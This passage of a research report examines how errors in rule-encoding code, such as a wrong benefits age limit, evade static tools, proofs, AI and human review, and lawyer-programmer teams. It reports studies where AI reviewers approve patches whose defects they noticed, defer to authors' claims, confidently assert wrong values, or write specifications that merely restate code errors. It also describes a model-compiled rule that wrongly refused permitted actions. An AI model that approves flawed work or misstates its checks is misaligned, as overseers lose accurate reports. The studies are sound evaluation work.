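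Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, attacked 654 files that had passed two scanners, and confirmed or partly confirmed that 95 of them, about one in seven, were exploitable. The files came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code, only some of it written by models, so the rate for ordinary generated code could be much lower.

General-purpose tools did no better on defects that researchers planted. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested nine free tools in their standard configurations, and together they detected 8 of 31 defects. The Rust compiler and its linter found six of those eight. Only CodeAssure, the dedicated checker under study, found the other 23. General-purpose tools can still produce many warnings. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counts 484,366 issues that static analysis attributed to AI-authored changes in 3,946 code repositories.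 A team can work through hundreds of warnings without finding one about the rule its program is supposed to apply.

### Which errors require knowledge of purpose

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest catalogue of errors in model-written code. It draws on 230 code changes in which developers fixed something they blamed on an AI tool, 453 exchanges in which a developer or ChatGPT pointed out a mistake, and interviews with 20 people who code with AI. It sorts the problems into 87 types. Functional errors made up 38.8 percent of the reports, and errors that a compiler or similar tool can detect made up about a quarter.

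The table lists some of the most common types of error and a few that matter for decision systems. The counts come from the paper, but the last column is this report's assessment of what it would take to find each error.

| Type of issue | Reports | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Function or attribute that does not exist | 68 | Compiler or type checker |
| Broken statement structure | 35 | Compiler |
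| Type error | 20 | Type checker |
| Missing import | 18 | Compiler or linter |
| Incorrect algorithm or strategy | 71 | Knowledge of the task |
| Missing edge case | 44 | Sometimes a type checker, otherwise knowledge of the task |
| Incomplete feature | 44 | The requirements |
| Existing but wrong library function | 36 | Knowledge of what the call is for |
| Incorrect conditional logic | 15 | The rule behind the condition |
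| Invalid fixed value or placeholder | 15 | The correct value |

The wrong SNAP age belongs in the last row, as does one of the study's own examples, in which GitHub's Copilot updated a software library to a new version and invented the checksum used to verify the download. The invented checksum would have shown up on the first run, because the script compares the checksum with the downloaded file and rejects a mismatch. The wrong age could go unnoticed, because a benefits program doesn't ordinarily compare its age limit with anything.

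These counts include only errors that somebody noticed, so they probably understate misreadings, which can go unnoticed for years. Tufano and colleagues could trace 70 issues to the developer's prompt. The requirements were incomplete in 43 of these, ambiguous in 24 and wrong in three.

Tools work better when people specify what the program is meant to do. With *Anota*, developers annotate code with its intended behaviour, and a monitor checks for violations while the program runs. *Anota* (2025) reports a comparison in which the method found all 35 vulnerabilities in scope, many of which depended on the application's business rules. SonarQube, the best of the conventional tools, found 18.

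### Rules that are well formed and wrong

Two studies from 2026 checked rules that models had translated from prose. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compiled the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into code. The compiled rules allow or block each action that an AI customer-service agent attempts. They are fixed and run without a model.

A model with 26 billion parameters read each clause five times and proposed rules, choosing conditions from a prepared list. Ordinary code then checked whether each rule could work. One unworkable rule came from an instruction to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. It blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have got past it. Other rules depended on information that the blocked tool never receives, or required the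 customer's approval just to look up a flight.

These structural checks repaired or rejected 36.7 percent of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13.2 percent of the 53 for the shop. After the researchers merged duplicates and dropped proposals that too few of the five readings supported, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function. The checks run in milliseconds and need only the rule, a list of tools and two tables prepared in advance.

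A rule can run without errors and still be wrong, so Yu and colleagues added a replay step. They ran the compiled rules over recorded conversations from before the rules existed and counted how often each rule would have blocked an action in a conversation that ended successfully. They treated a rule as suspect if it blocked at least 90 percent of such actions. The replay exposed a misread clause in a telephone company's policy that they used during development. The clause told staff to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule had passed every structural check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

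The replay flagged nothing in the airline and shop rules, but one airline rule was based on a misreading of the policy. Under the policy, "basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiled rule blocked every use of the tool that changes a reservation's flights. Agents also use that tool to change the cabin, which another clause allows even for basic economy if the flights stay the same. The rule wrongly refused at least four such changes in the sample the researchers examined.

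Yu and colleagues had also written reference rules by hand, which agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled airline rules made in a replay. But the reference rule for basic economy contained the same misreading, so the comparison could not expose it. The researchers found the error when they gave a stronger model the full policy and the conversations, then checked its objections against the recorded facts. Even that model misread the clause in one of the four cases. This shows that a person and a model can read a sentence the same wrong way when the exception is in another clause. The compiled rules were still useful, since by the reference rules' count, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent.

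In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked a January 2024 version of ChatGPT to translate four legal statements into a formal notation for obligations. In a warm-up exercise, the model called a nonexistent function, `ValidLicenseQ`, and the code failed at once. Three of the four later translations ran and looked right but were wrong. Wiles accepted all three and found the errors only while preparing the paper.

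One statement required a manager's secretary to write down anything the manager was obliged to do. The model wrote a test for Dave, who is not a manager, with a comment saying that no obligation should arise. The code imposed one anyway, because it checked only whether the action was on a list and ignored who the person was. Many linters can report an unused argument, so a static tool might have flagged this line. Another rule required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The generated code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station counted as zero kilometres away. A static tool would have been less likely to catch this error, because each function in the code exists and receives the right kind of value.

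The model is old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, but the airline rule is from October 2026 and is of the same kind.

### What a proof guarantees

A formal proof lets an author state exactly what a program must do, which type declarations usually don't. The author writes a precondition P, describing the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition Q, describing what must be true of the result. A verifier works backwards through the code C to find the weakest condition on the inputs that guarantees Q, written wp(C, Q). It then has to prove, for every possible input, that

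P ⟹ wp(C, Q).

An automatic solver usually attempts this step. A proof about a loop also requires a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass.

If the proof succeeds, no input that satisfies the precondition P can make the program return a result that violates the postcondition Q. This is especially useful for eligibility rules, which combine age, income, household size, deductions and dates, because a fault may appear only in a combination that no tester would try. If the specification is correct, a proof rules out every such fault, including a forgotten branch or a `>` that should be `>=`. The guarantee still depends on the verifier being correct and on any axioms the author added being true.

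A more powerful solver would not catch the error in the SNAP age limit, because when the specification uses 65, the formula to be proved does not contain the regulation's 60. The same is true of proofs in Lean, a language in which models have written tax programs.

### Specifications written by models

Writing specifications takes skill and time, which is a reason to have a model write them too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with their reasoning modes switched off, wrote a specification for each program from the task description and the program itself, without being told whether the program was correct. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the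 specification. If the specification is faithful, the proof should fail for an incorrect program.

Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that the researchers' automated tests classed as faithful. The true share may be higher for GPT-5.5, because many of its specifications were too complex to classify. Many proofs failed for unhelpful reasons, such as an incorrect specification.

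The verifier accepted incorrect programs in 185 of 2,709 attempts and correct programs in 277 of 1,500, so a successful proof was only about 2.7 times as likely for a correct program as for an incorrect one. For GPT-5.5 alone the ratio was about seven, so stronger models do help. In 111 of the 185 cases where the verifier accepted an incorrect program, the specification repeated the program's error, much as generated tests do. In the other 74, the specification was too weak to exclude the error.

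Benefit rules consist largely of comparisons and branches, with fewer loops. On the contest programs without loops, the verifier used the three models' specifications and accepted 57 percent of the correct programs and 22 percent of the incorrect ones. It accepted both correct and incorrect programs much more often when the code was simple.

Showing the model the program seems to cause some of these errors, but when the models saw only the description and the function's inputs and outputs, the verifier accepted just 9 percent of the correct programs. Wang and colleagues also had the model work out the expected behaviour from the description before consulting the program. With repeated rounds of repair, this raised the share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification from 25 to 29 percent, although GPT-5.5's results got slightly worse during the repair rounds.

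One of their examples shows why an easy proof may be worth little. The task was to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows by one layer at each step, and the program correctly returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification that repeated this formula. The verifier accepted it immediately, but the proof only compared the formula with itself. When GPT-5.5 also saw the task description, it wrote a specification that defined the count layer by layer, as the task did. Proving that the formula matches this definition would have shown that the program did what the task asked, but the proof requires induction and the solver could not find it.

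Weak specifications can be hard to spot because they are true. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a model asserting that a list's length is at least zero, which holds whether or not the program is correct. According to *TrustedCode* (2026), a model faced with a complex postcondition fell back on the simplest specification available. A postcondition that is too weak makes the proof easier. Errors in the supporting parts of a proof are less dangerous because they generally stop the verifier from completing it, so somebody has to look at them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found errors of this kind in loop invariants that were missing, too weak or too strong.

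Proof is most attractive when the specification is much simpler than the program. A sorting program may be long and intricate, but its specification requires only that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. A person can check that specification at a glance. Benefit and tax rules seldom have such a short one, because the law defines the correct amount by setting out the calculation. A full specification is then roughly as long as the program, and whoever checks it has to read the same definitions, exceptions and cross-references.

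## Review by programmers and by other models

A reviewer can question a program's specification as well as its code. In most software teams, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, a page that shows the added and deleted lines under a short description. The reviewer reads it, perhaps opens related files or runs the tests, and approves the change or asks for corrections.

A reviewer who knows programming can spot many bugs from the code alone, such as a loop that stops one item early or a comment that contradicts the line below it. A misread rule usually can't be seen in the code, so the reviewer has to know the rule already or have a reason to look it up. Sometimes reading one provision isn't enough. The airline's ban on changing basic economy flights, for example, had an exception in another clause. A lawyer or an experienced caseworker may know where such exceptions are, but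 the reviewer is usually another programmer or, increasingly, another model.

### Programmers who start from a model's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether a model's comments help people review code. They planted problems in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, almost all of them working professionals. For a third of the reviews, the developers had no existing review to work from. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem and said that a machine had produced it, though the researchers had written it themselves.

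Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found a median of half the planted problems, the same as developers who worked alone. ChatGPT had already found 42 percent of the problems on average, so the developers who used its review added very little. They reported more issues in total than those who worked alone, 11.8 per review against 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. ChatGPT missed some serious bugs, including one that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

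The model's review saved no time either. Developers took 42 minutes on average without it and 56 with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the complete list of problems didn't make them faster, since they still had to check each comment against the code.

The developers also concentrated on the lines that the supplied review mentioned, while those who worked alone commented on a wider range. If a model's review doesn't mention an age limit, a person who starts from that review may be less likely to look at the limit. The researchers suggest showing the model's comments only after the reviewer has finished.

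GPT-4 is an old model and the experiment was small, but the researchers chose programs that any experienced developer could understand without special knowledge, such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. Developers working alone still missed about half the planted problems, and to review a benefits program they would also need to know the benefits rules.

### Agents that review without help

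Current models are much better reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark from 1,000 past pull requests in 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that developers later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and the other half were found afterwards. An agent could explore the project and run code, but was not told that there was a bug. It got credit if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

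The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. It averaged 71.9 percent and cost about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, scored 47.7 percent.

The agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. Agents also did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of files, and changes meant to fix an earlier bug. On 800 further tasks from two large private codebases at one company, detection fell by up to 25.5 points. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop in detection.

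Agents that missed the bug had usually opened the right file. In runs by the strongest models, the agent opened the file that contained the bug 95.6 percent of the time but identified the bug only 56.2 percent of the time. Agents mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8 percent of their steps.

Some agents also assumed that what the author had written was correct. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had stated in a code comment and in the description of the change that the condition worked. In another project, Opus 5 judged the rest of the file against the faulty line. A comment such as "elderly means 65 or older" could mislead a reviewing agent in the same way.

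Like the catalogue of errors in model-written code, this benchmark includes only bugs that somebody noticed, so its detection rates are probably too high for misread rules.

### Planted bugs that require domain knowledge

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, studied bugs that a reader can recognise only by knowing the rule. Each of the three experiments used five short Python functions with one planted bug each. A model reviewed each function five times without a specification. Zietsman also wrote scenarios that state an input and the required result, which a tool runs as tests. The scenarios caught all 15 bugs, which is unsurprising because Zietsman wrote each one to target a known bug.

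The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in dividing a list into pages. Claude caught every bug in every run. One bug involved the rule that century years are leap years only if divisible by 400, which is a fact about the calendar rather than programming but appears in many programming exercises. A model can evidently catch a misread rule if the rule is well known enough.

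In the second experiment, the code broke the conventions of particular fields. Claude caught three of the bugs in every run: an insurance premium based on a fixed 365-day year, a flat tax where the rules call for brackets, and an aircraft maintenance check that required two limits to be reached when either should have triggered it. Zietsman noticed afterwards that the code contained clues to all three. A bare 365, for instance, looks suspicious to a programmer. Claude caught a fourth bug, which based an option pool on the wrong company valuation, in four runs out of five.

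It never caught the fifth, which concerned interest rates. Suppose a bank knows the values y₁ and y₂ at two dates and needs one for a date in between, a fraction w of the way along. Linear interpolation gives

y = (1 − w)y₁ + w·y₂,

while log-linear interpolation does the same with logarithms:

ln y = (1 − w) ln y₁ + w ln y₂.

Halfway between 2 and 8, linear interpolation gives 5 and log-linear interpolation gives 4. The function used the linear method, but Zietsman considers log-linear the market convention. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the input was sorted and declared the function correct. This was a reasonable reading, since the code implemented a standard method without any programming error. Financial firms use several interpolation methods, so only a document stating which one applies could show that this one was wrong.

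The first version of this experiment had included such a document by accident. The description at the top of each function stated the convention, so Claude could compare the code with it. Zietsman realised that this tested the value of a specification rather than the model's knowledge, and replaced the descriptions with neutral ones. The paper gives no detection rates for the earlier run, so we can't tell from it how much the specification helped. It cites SGCR, a system that reviews code against specifications written by people. Developers adopted 90.9 percent more of its suggestions than of an ordinary reviewing model's, though this doesn't measure how many bugs it caught. Zietsman also cites two studies by Jin and Chen, in which models that compared code with requirements in prose often rejected correct code.

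The third experiment used four reviewing models and five new functions. The table shows how often each model caught each bug in five attempts.

| What the function handles | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
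| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves required by international rules, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. Claude gave the swapped values as the official ones in all five reviews. The swap is plausible because a larger aircraft might seem to need a larger reserve, much as 65 seems a natural age for "elderly". No model caught the error in the diagnosis function, which accepted a code for an external cause, such as an accident, as the main diagnosis.

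Amazon Q at first caught the gas bug five times out of five, but only twice after Zietsman deleted an unused line that hinted at the problem. Gemini initially found the specification files and read them before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat its reviews without access to the files. In an agency, it would be useful for a reviewer to look up the rule unprompted.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often reviewers catch bugs. A reviewer that catches a bug 45 percent of the time would miss it five times in a row about once in twenty tries, so a score of zero out of five is compatible with a wide range of rates. The 100 reviews in the last experiment cover only five bugs, which were designed to test the hypothesis and don't represent the mistakes that models ordinarily make. The experiments show that a model can miss a rule repeatedly and with confidence, and that another model may get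 it right, but not how often either happens or how a current model would do with SNAP.

### More effort or a different model

A team that distrusts a model's review can have the model think for longer or ask a different model. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tried both in November 2026, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Shen and Zhang work at Trust My Bot, which develops a tool that has a model review code before it goes into a project. The researchers collected 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those patches failed the stronger tests of the SWE-ABS project. Three Claude 5.5 models, which had the problem description and could run code, reviewed every patch at three levels of effort.

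| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | low | 37 | 2 | 4.4¢ |
| | medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5¢ |
| | high | 25 | 2 | 12.0¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5 | low | 36 | 2 | 2.3¢ |
| | medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7¢ |
| | high | 27 | 3 | 4.7¢ |
| Haiku 5.5 | low | 43 | 2 | 0.2¢ |
| | medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4¢ |
| | high | 28 | 4 | 0.8¢ |

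More effort helped every model, although Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. At high effort, the cheapest model performed nearly as well as the most expensive one. The best combination still accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches.

Some of those acceptances may have been right, because the stronger tests are based on the developers' official fix, which can do more than the original problem required. The researchers had a model check this, and it rated the tested behaviour as clearly required by the problem description for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and as not required for 32. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of the six. Without the 32 doubtful patches, the evidence that more effort helps was no longer conclusive for any model.

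In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had described the defect in its comments. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. A reviewer of benefits code might likewise notice an unusual age limit but approve the code because the limit seems minor, so the instructions should probably make any departure from the regulation a reason to reject.

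Opus had apparently seen many of the official fixes in training, but remembering them didn't seem to help either. It accepted 71 percent of wrong patches in reviews that relied on such memories and 46 percent in reviews that did not. Perhaps it approved patches that resembled what it remembered, though those patches may have been harder to judge.

### Errors that writer and reviewer share

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The same applies to a model that reviews another model's code. The probability that a misreading gets through is

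P(writer misreads) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the writer misread).

The second factor can be much higher than the reviewer's usual miss rate if the two models misread a rule in the same way, as can happen with a program and its tests. Zietsman compares this with a basic condition in machine learning, that combining several models reduces errors only to the extent that they fail independently.

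The results of Shen and colleagues can be used to estimate how often two reviewers miss the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If they had failed independently, about 13 patches would have been accepted by both, but the actual number was 21. Across all nine settings, differences between patches explained 56 percent of the variation in what the reviewers caught, and differences in model and effort explained 5 percent.

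Those models all come from Anthropic, and the evidence that a reviewer from another company would do better is mixed. In Zietsman's third experiment, Gemini caught the fuel error that Claude missed, but GPT-5.4 had the same hits and misses as Claude. Yang and colleagues had one agent combine three independent reviews. Detection rose from about 57 to 61 percent when all three came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and to about 60 percent when one each came from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both arrangements cost about three and a half times as much as a single review.

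Human reviewers and agents also tend to miss the same bugs, since the agents did worse on those the humans had missed. But the human reviewers and the best agent together caught 82.1 percent of the bugs, ten percentage points more than the agent alone.

These figures compare one reviewer with another. None of the studies measured how often a model that has misread a rule then approves its own misreading. Zietsman's bugs were planted, so the model that wrote the code had not misunderstood anything. The fuel example comes closest, because a model that defends the swapped reserves in five reviews would quite likely have written them that way itself.

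### More code for each reviewer

Reviewers also have more code to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

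The company coped mainly by relying on automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Roughly half of pull requests still received an approval without comment. Such an approval leaves no evidence that anyone looked up a rule, though the reviewer may have read the code carefully.

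Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. That is some reassurance about crashes and other obvious failures, but almost none about misread rules, whose number could double without affecting the revert rate. A misreading leads to a revert only if somebody notices a wrong result, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of correcting it. A crash gets attention at once, but the faulty SNAP program keeps running and sends a 62-year-old applicant an ordinary-looking denial. She has no reason to appeal if she doesn't know the rule, and if she does appeal and wins, the agency may correct only her case. If the error reaches a programmer, the natural fix is to change 65 to 60, which does not count as a revert.

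He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written changes. Within 7 or 14 days of such a change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. Two weeks is a short time to discover a misread rule. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, since these measures miss defects and incidents that lead to neither a revert nor a quick fix.

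Other data suggest that review is becoming less thorough, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, their human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the figure was 46 percent.

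By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that people were reviewing more of the code that agents write for public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' accepted changes had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14 percent, the same as for changes by people. However, for 40.1 percent of the agents' changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than other code depends on whether these reviews count as independent. This matters for misread rules because a developer who misread the rule and wrote "65" in the prompt will see nothing wrong with 65 in the program.

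Labelling code as AI-assisted may not make reviewers more careful. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers rate the same four pieces of code under different labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the ratings or the number of comments. The engineers did rate the same code higher when its author was labelled as senior.

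In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who were willing to review AI-written code if the change was limited in scope and came with a rationale, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer for it. When this information is missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct it. For an age limit in a benefits program, a citation to the regulation would supply the rationale.

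## Lawyers and programmers coding the same legal text

A programmer who reviews benefits code may not know the benefits rules. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding a lawyer to the team helps. Fifteen teams turned the same passage of a US statute into software, some with a legal partner and some without. Thirteen of the fifteen programs gave wrong or incomplete advice, and having a legal partner made little visible difference. Recordings of the teams at work also show how competent programmers come to misread a rule.

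### A short passage of bankruptcy law

Bankruptcy frees people from many debts, but section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code lists debts that survive it. The excerpt used in the experiment covered three kinds: debts from fraud, embezzlement or larceny; "domestic support obligations", such as child support; and obligations to repay money received for education. Educational debts survive unless repayment would "impose an undue hardship on the debtor and the debtor's dependents".

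Lawyers call a rule determinate when they agree on its meaning and can predict how courts will apply it. The structure of the list is determinate, because every court judges each debt separately. Someone who owes child support and medical bills may be freed from the medical bills but still owes the child support.

"Undue hardship" is indeterminate because it leaves the judge discretion in each case. Escher and colleagues report that most federal appeals courts follow the Brunner standard, named after a 1987 case. Under it, debtors must prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this situation is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two federal circuits use the more lenient "totality of circumstances" standard, which weighs the debtor's resources, necessary expenses and any other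 relevant facts.

Some scholars argue that governments can safely automate determinate rules and should leave the rest to people. The excerpt contained both kinds of rule, so it could serve as a test of that advice.

The 25 participants were 19 programmers, all advanced students or recent graduates with industry experience, and six law students who had worked in legal jobs. Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs with each other, and six each worked with a law student. Each solo programmer or pair received the excerpt and the beginnings of a small website. They had to write a tool that uses people's answers about their situation to predict whether the excerpt applies to them, and they could look up anything online.

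### Wrong advice from the determinate part

The researchers graded the tools by inventing debtors with different combinations of debts and checking whether each tool gave correct advice about all of them. Eight of the nine tools written by programmers alone failed, as did five of the six written by mixed teams. All of these failures concerned the structure of the list, which was expected to be easy.

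Some tools stopped as soon as they found one debt on the list. A simplified version in Python could look like this:

```python
def advice(fraud: bool, support: bool, loan: bool, hardship: bool) -> str:
    if fraud:
        return "You will still owe the fraud debt."
    if support:
        return "You will still owe the support debt."
    if loan and not hardship:
        return "You will still owe the student loan."
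    return "None of these exceptions applies."
```

Each message is correct for a person with a single debt. Four tests, one for each message, cover every statement and branch, and all pass. But a parent who owes child support and also has a student loan that causes undue hardship sees only the message about child support, not the one saying that a court might forgive the loan. Only a test with two debts would reveal the omission, and a tester who misunderstood the list would have no reason to write one.

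Other teams read unrelated items as connected. Several concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right", but added, "that seems like what it's saying".

### Definitions from the wrong field of law

The programmers spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. Most programmers searched for a word from the excerpt without mentioning bankruptcy, and they never discussed whether one website was more reliable or relevant than another. One searched for "dependents", found pages about tax law and looked no further, unaware that bankruptcy law defines the term differently. Two teams searched for "undue hardship" and copied language from the Americans with Disabilities Act, even though the pages they used referred to employers, not debtors.

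This kind of error is easy to make because statutes reuse ordinary words with different meanings. Escher and colleagues note that the US Code defines "child" several dozen times, sometimes by family relationship and sometimes by age. Someone coding SNAP's rules could likewise copy an official definition of an elderly person accurately and still get the wrong age, because the definition belongs to another programme. A citation next to the number would reveal the mistake.

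More research would not have solved everything, because three of the programmer-only teams found the Brunner standard and still left it out. Some of their members even highlighted it on the screen, but the teams thought the tool should keep to the words of the statute. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) trace this view to a well-known 1986 project that coded the British Nationality Act and reported "little difficulty" in resolving ambiguities. They contrast it with the approach of courts, which now consider context when reading statutes, and cite an analysis that found 48 possible readings of one two-sentence provision.

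The table shows what the teams did with "undue hardship".

| Treatment in the tool | Programmers only (9 teams) | Programmer and law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that no student loan could be forgiven | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Made the courts' standards stricter and more exact | 0 | 5 |
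| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

All the law students recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, but five of them helped to write a test harsher than the one judges apply. The law students knew the standards but changed them because they assumed that a computer needs sharp categories. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people who were not poor by that measure. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges have allowed debtors enough for a television or a pet.

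### Why a legal partner did not reliably help

In the mixed teams, the law student interpreted the statute and the programmer wrote the code. When spoken explanations caused confusion, most law students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, which became the program's specification.

The outlines were often incomplete. Some did not specify whether the tool should stop or go on to the next question after a "yes", and some did not cover people with several debts, so the programmer had to guess. Several of these law students had explained the law correctly in conversation, so their teams' errors arose when the students turned a correct interpretation into a specification. The programmer could not tell that anything was missing.

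Once an outline was written, the programmers treated it as final. Some kept following it even after their partner had asked for a change. When one law student pointed out that the tool skipped to the wrong question, the programmer answered that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged.

Two teams got the structure right. One paired a law student with a programmer, and the two kept returning to the law as they worked. The law student read court decisions aloud, and the programmer's questions led to changes in the design. The law student also asked what each file did and eventually wrote the instructions as pseudocode. Their tool built its message by adding advice for each debt in turn, which avoids the error in the Python example. The other team was a pair of programmers. One thought the items in the list depended on each other, so the other looked up the section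 and found an explanation by the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit organisation, that settled their disagreement.

The results, one success in six teams and one in nine, are too few to show whether lawyers make success more likely. The recordings are better evidence of how the collaboration broke down.

### Why the participants did not notice

Every team tested its tool, but the testers judged the results by their own understanding of the law. If they believed that child support ruled out all other relief, a tool that stopped at child support seemed to work. Half of the law students took no part in the testing because they regarded it as technical work. When a test went wrong in one team, the programmer tried again with slightly different answers, and the law student accepted that the bug was gone.

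Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants how they would use their tools. Sixteen of the 19 programmers would put theirs on a website that gives legal advice, and 15 would let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students would allow the website use, but none would allow the court use. Two programmers whose partners had discussed the law with them at length, including the one in the successful mixed team, also refused to let the tool be used to decide cases.

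One programmer who had worked alone was happy for a court to use the tool if a lawyer first checked each of its ten or so possible outcomes. This is sensible because the lawyer's answers would not come from the program. The lawyer would also have to consider people with several debts, since a list of the tool's outcomes wouldn't show which were missing.

The experiment took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and no team used a language model. The participants were students or recent graduates who had at most five hours and did not have to write unit tests or analyse the requirements. Escher and colleagues say that these conditions resemble nonprofit projects and hackathons, and they warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their tax software over decades. But every team finished early, so a lack of time does not explain the errors.

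### Lawyers who code the same statute

People with legal training also write different programs from the same text. For *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), three legally trained research assistants coded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. They worked separately in the first week. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then coded other sections on their own.

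A "term" here is a basic statement that can be true or false, such as "the work is a literary work", and a rule combines several of them. The researchers compared each pair of coders by the formula

similarity = (number of items the two coders share) / (average number of items per coder).

If one coder uses 20 terms and another uses 30, with 5 in common, their similarity is 5/25, or 20 percent. The table gives the averages before and after the researchers tidied up the code, for instance by standardising names and verb tenses.

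| | Terms as written | Terms after tidying | Rules as written | Rules after tidying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working separately | 4.3% | 39.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
| After agreeing on key terms | 57.6% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |

Much of the coders' initial disagreement was only about names. Rules can also look different but give the same answers, as when one coder writes "if A or B, then C" and another writes a separate rule for each condition. But some differences were legal. The Act permits certain uses of a work "for the purpose of research or study". One coder treated this as a single purpose and another as two, and an Australian court has considered research and study separately. Another provision lists five matters that "shall" guide a decision, and one of the three coders left out the obligation. The coding language accepts all these versions, so its error checks can't show which one follows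 the law.

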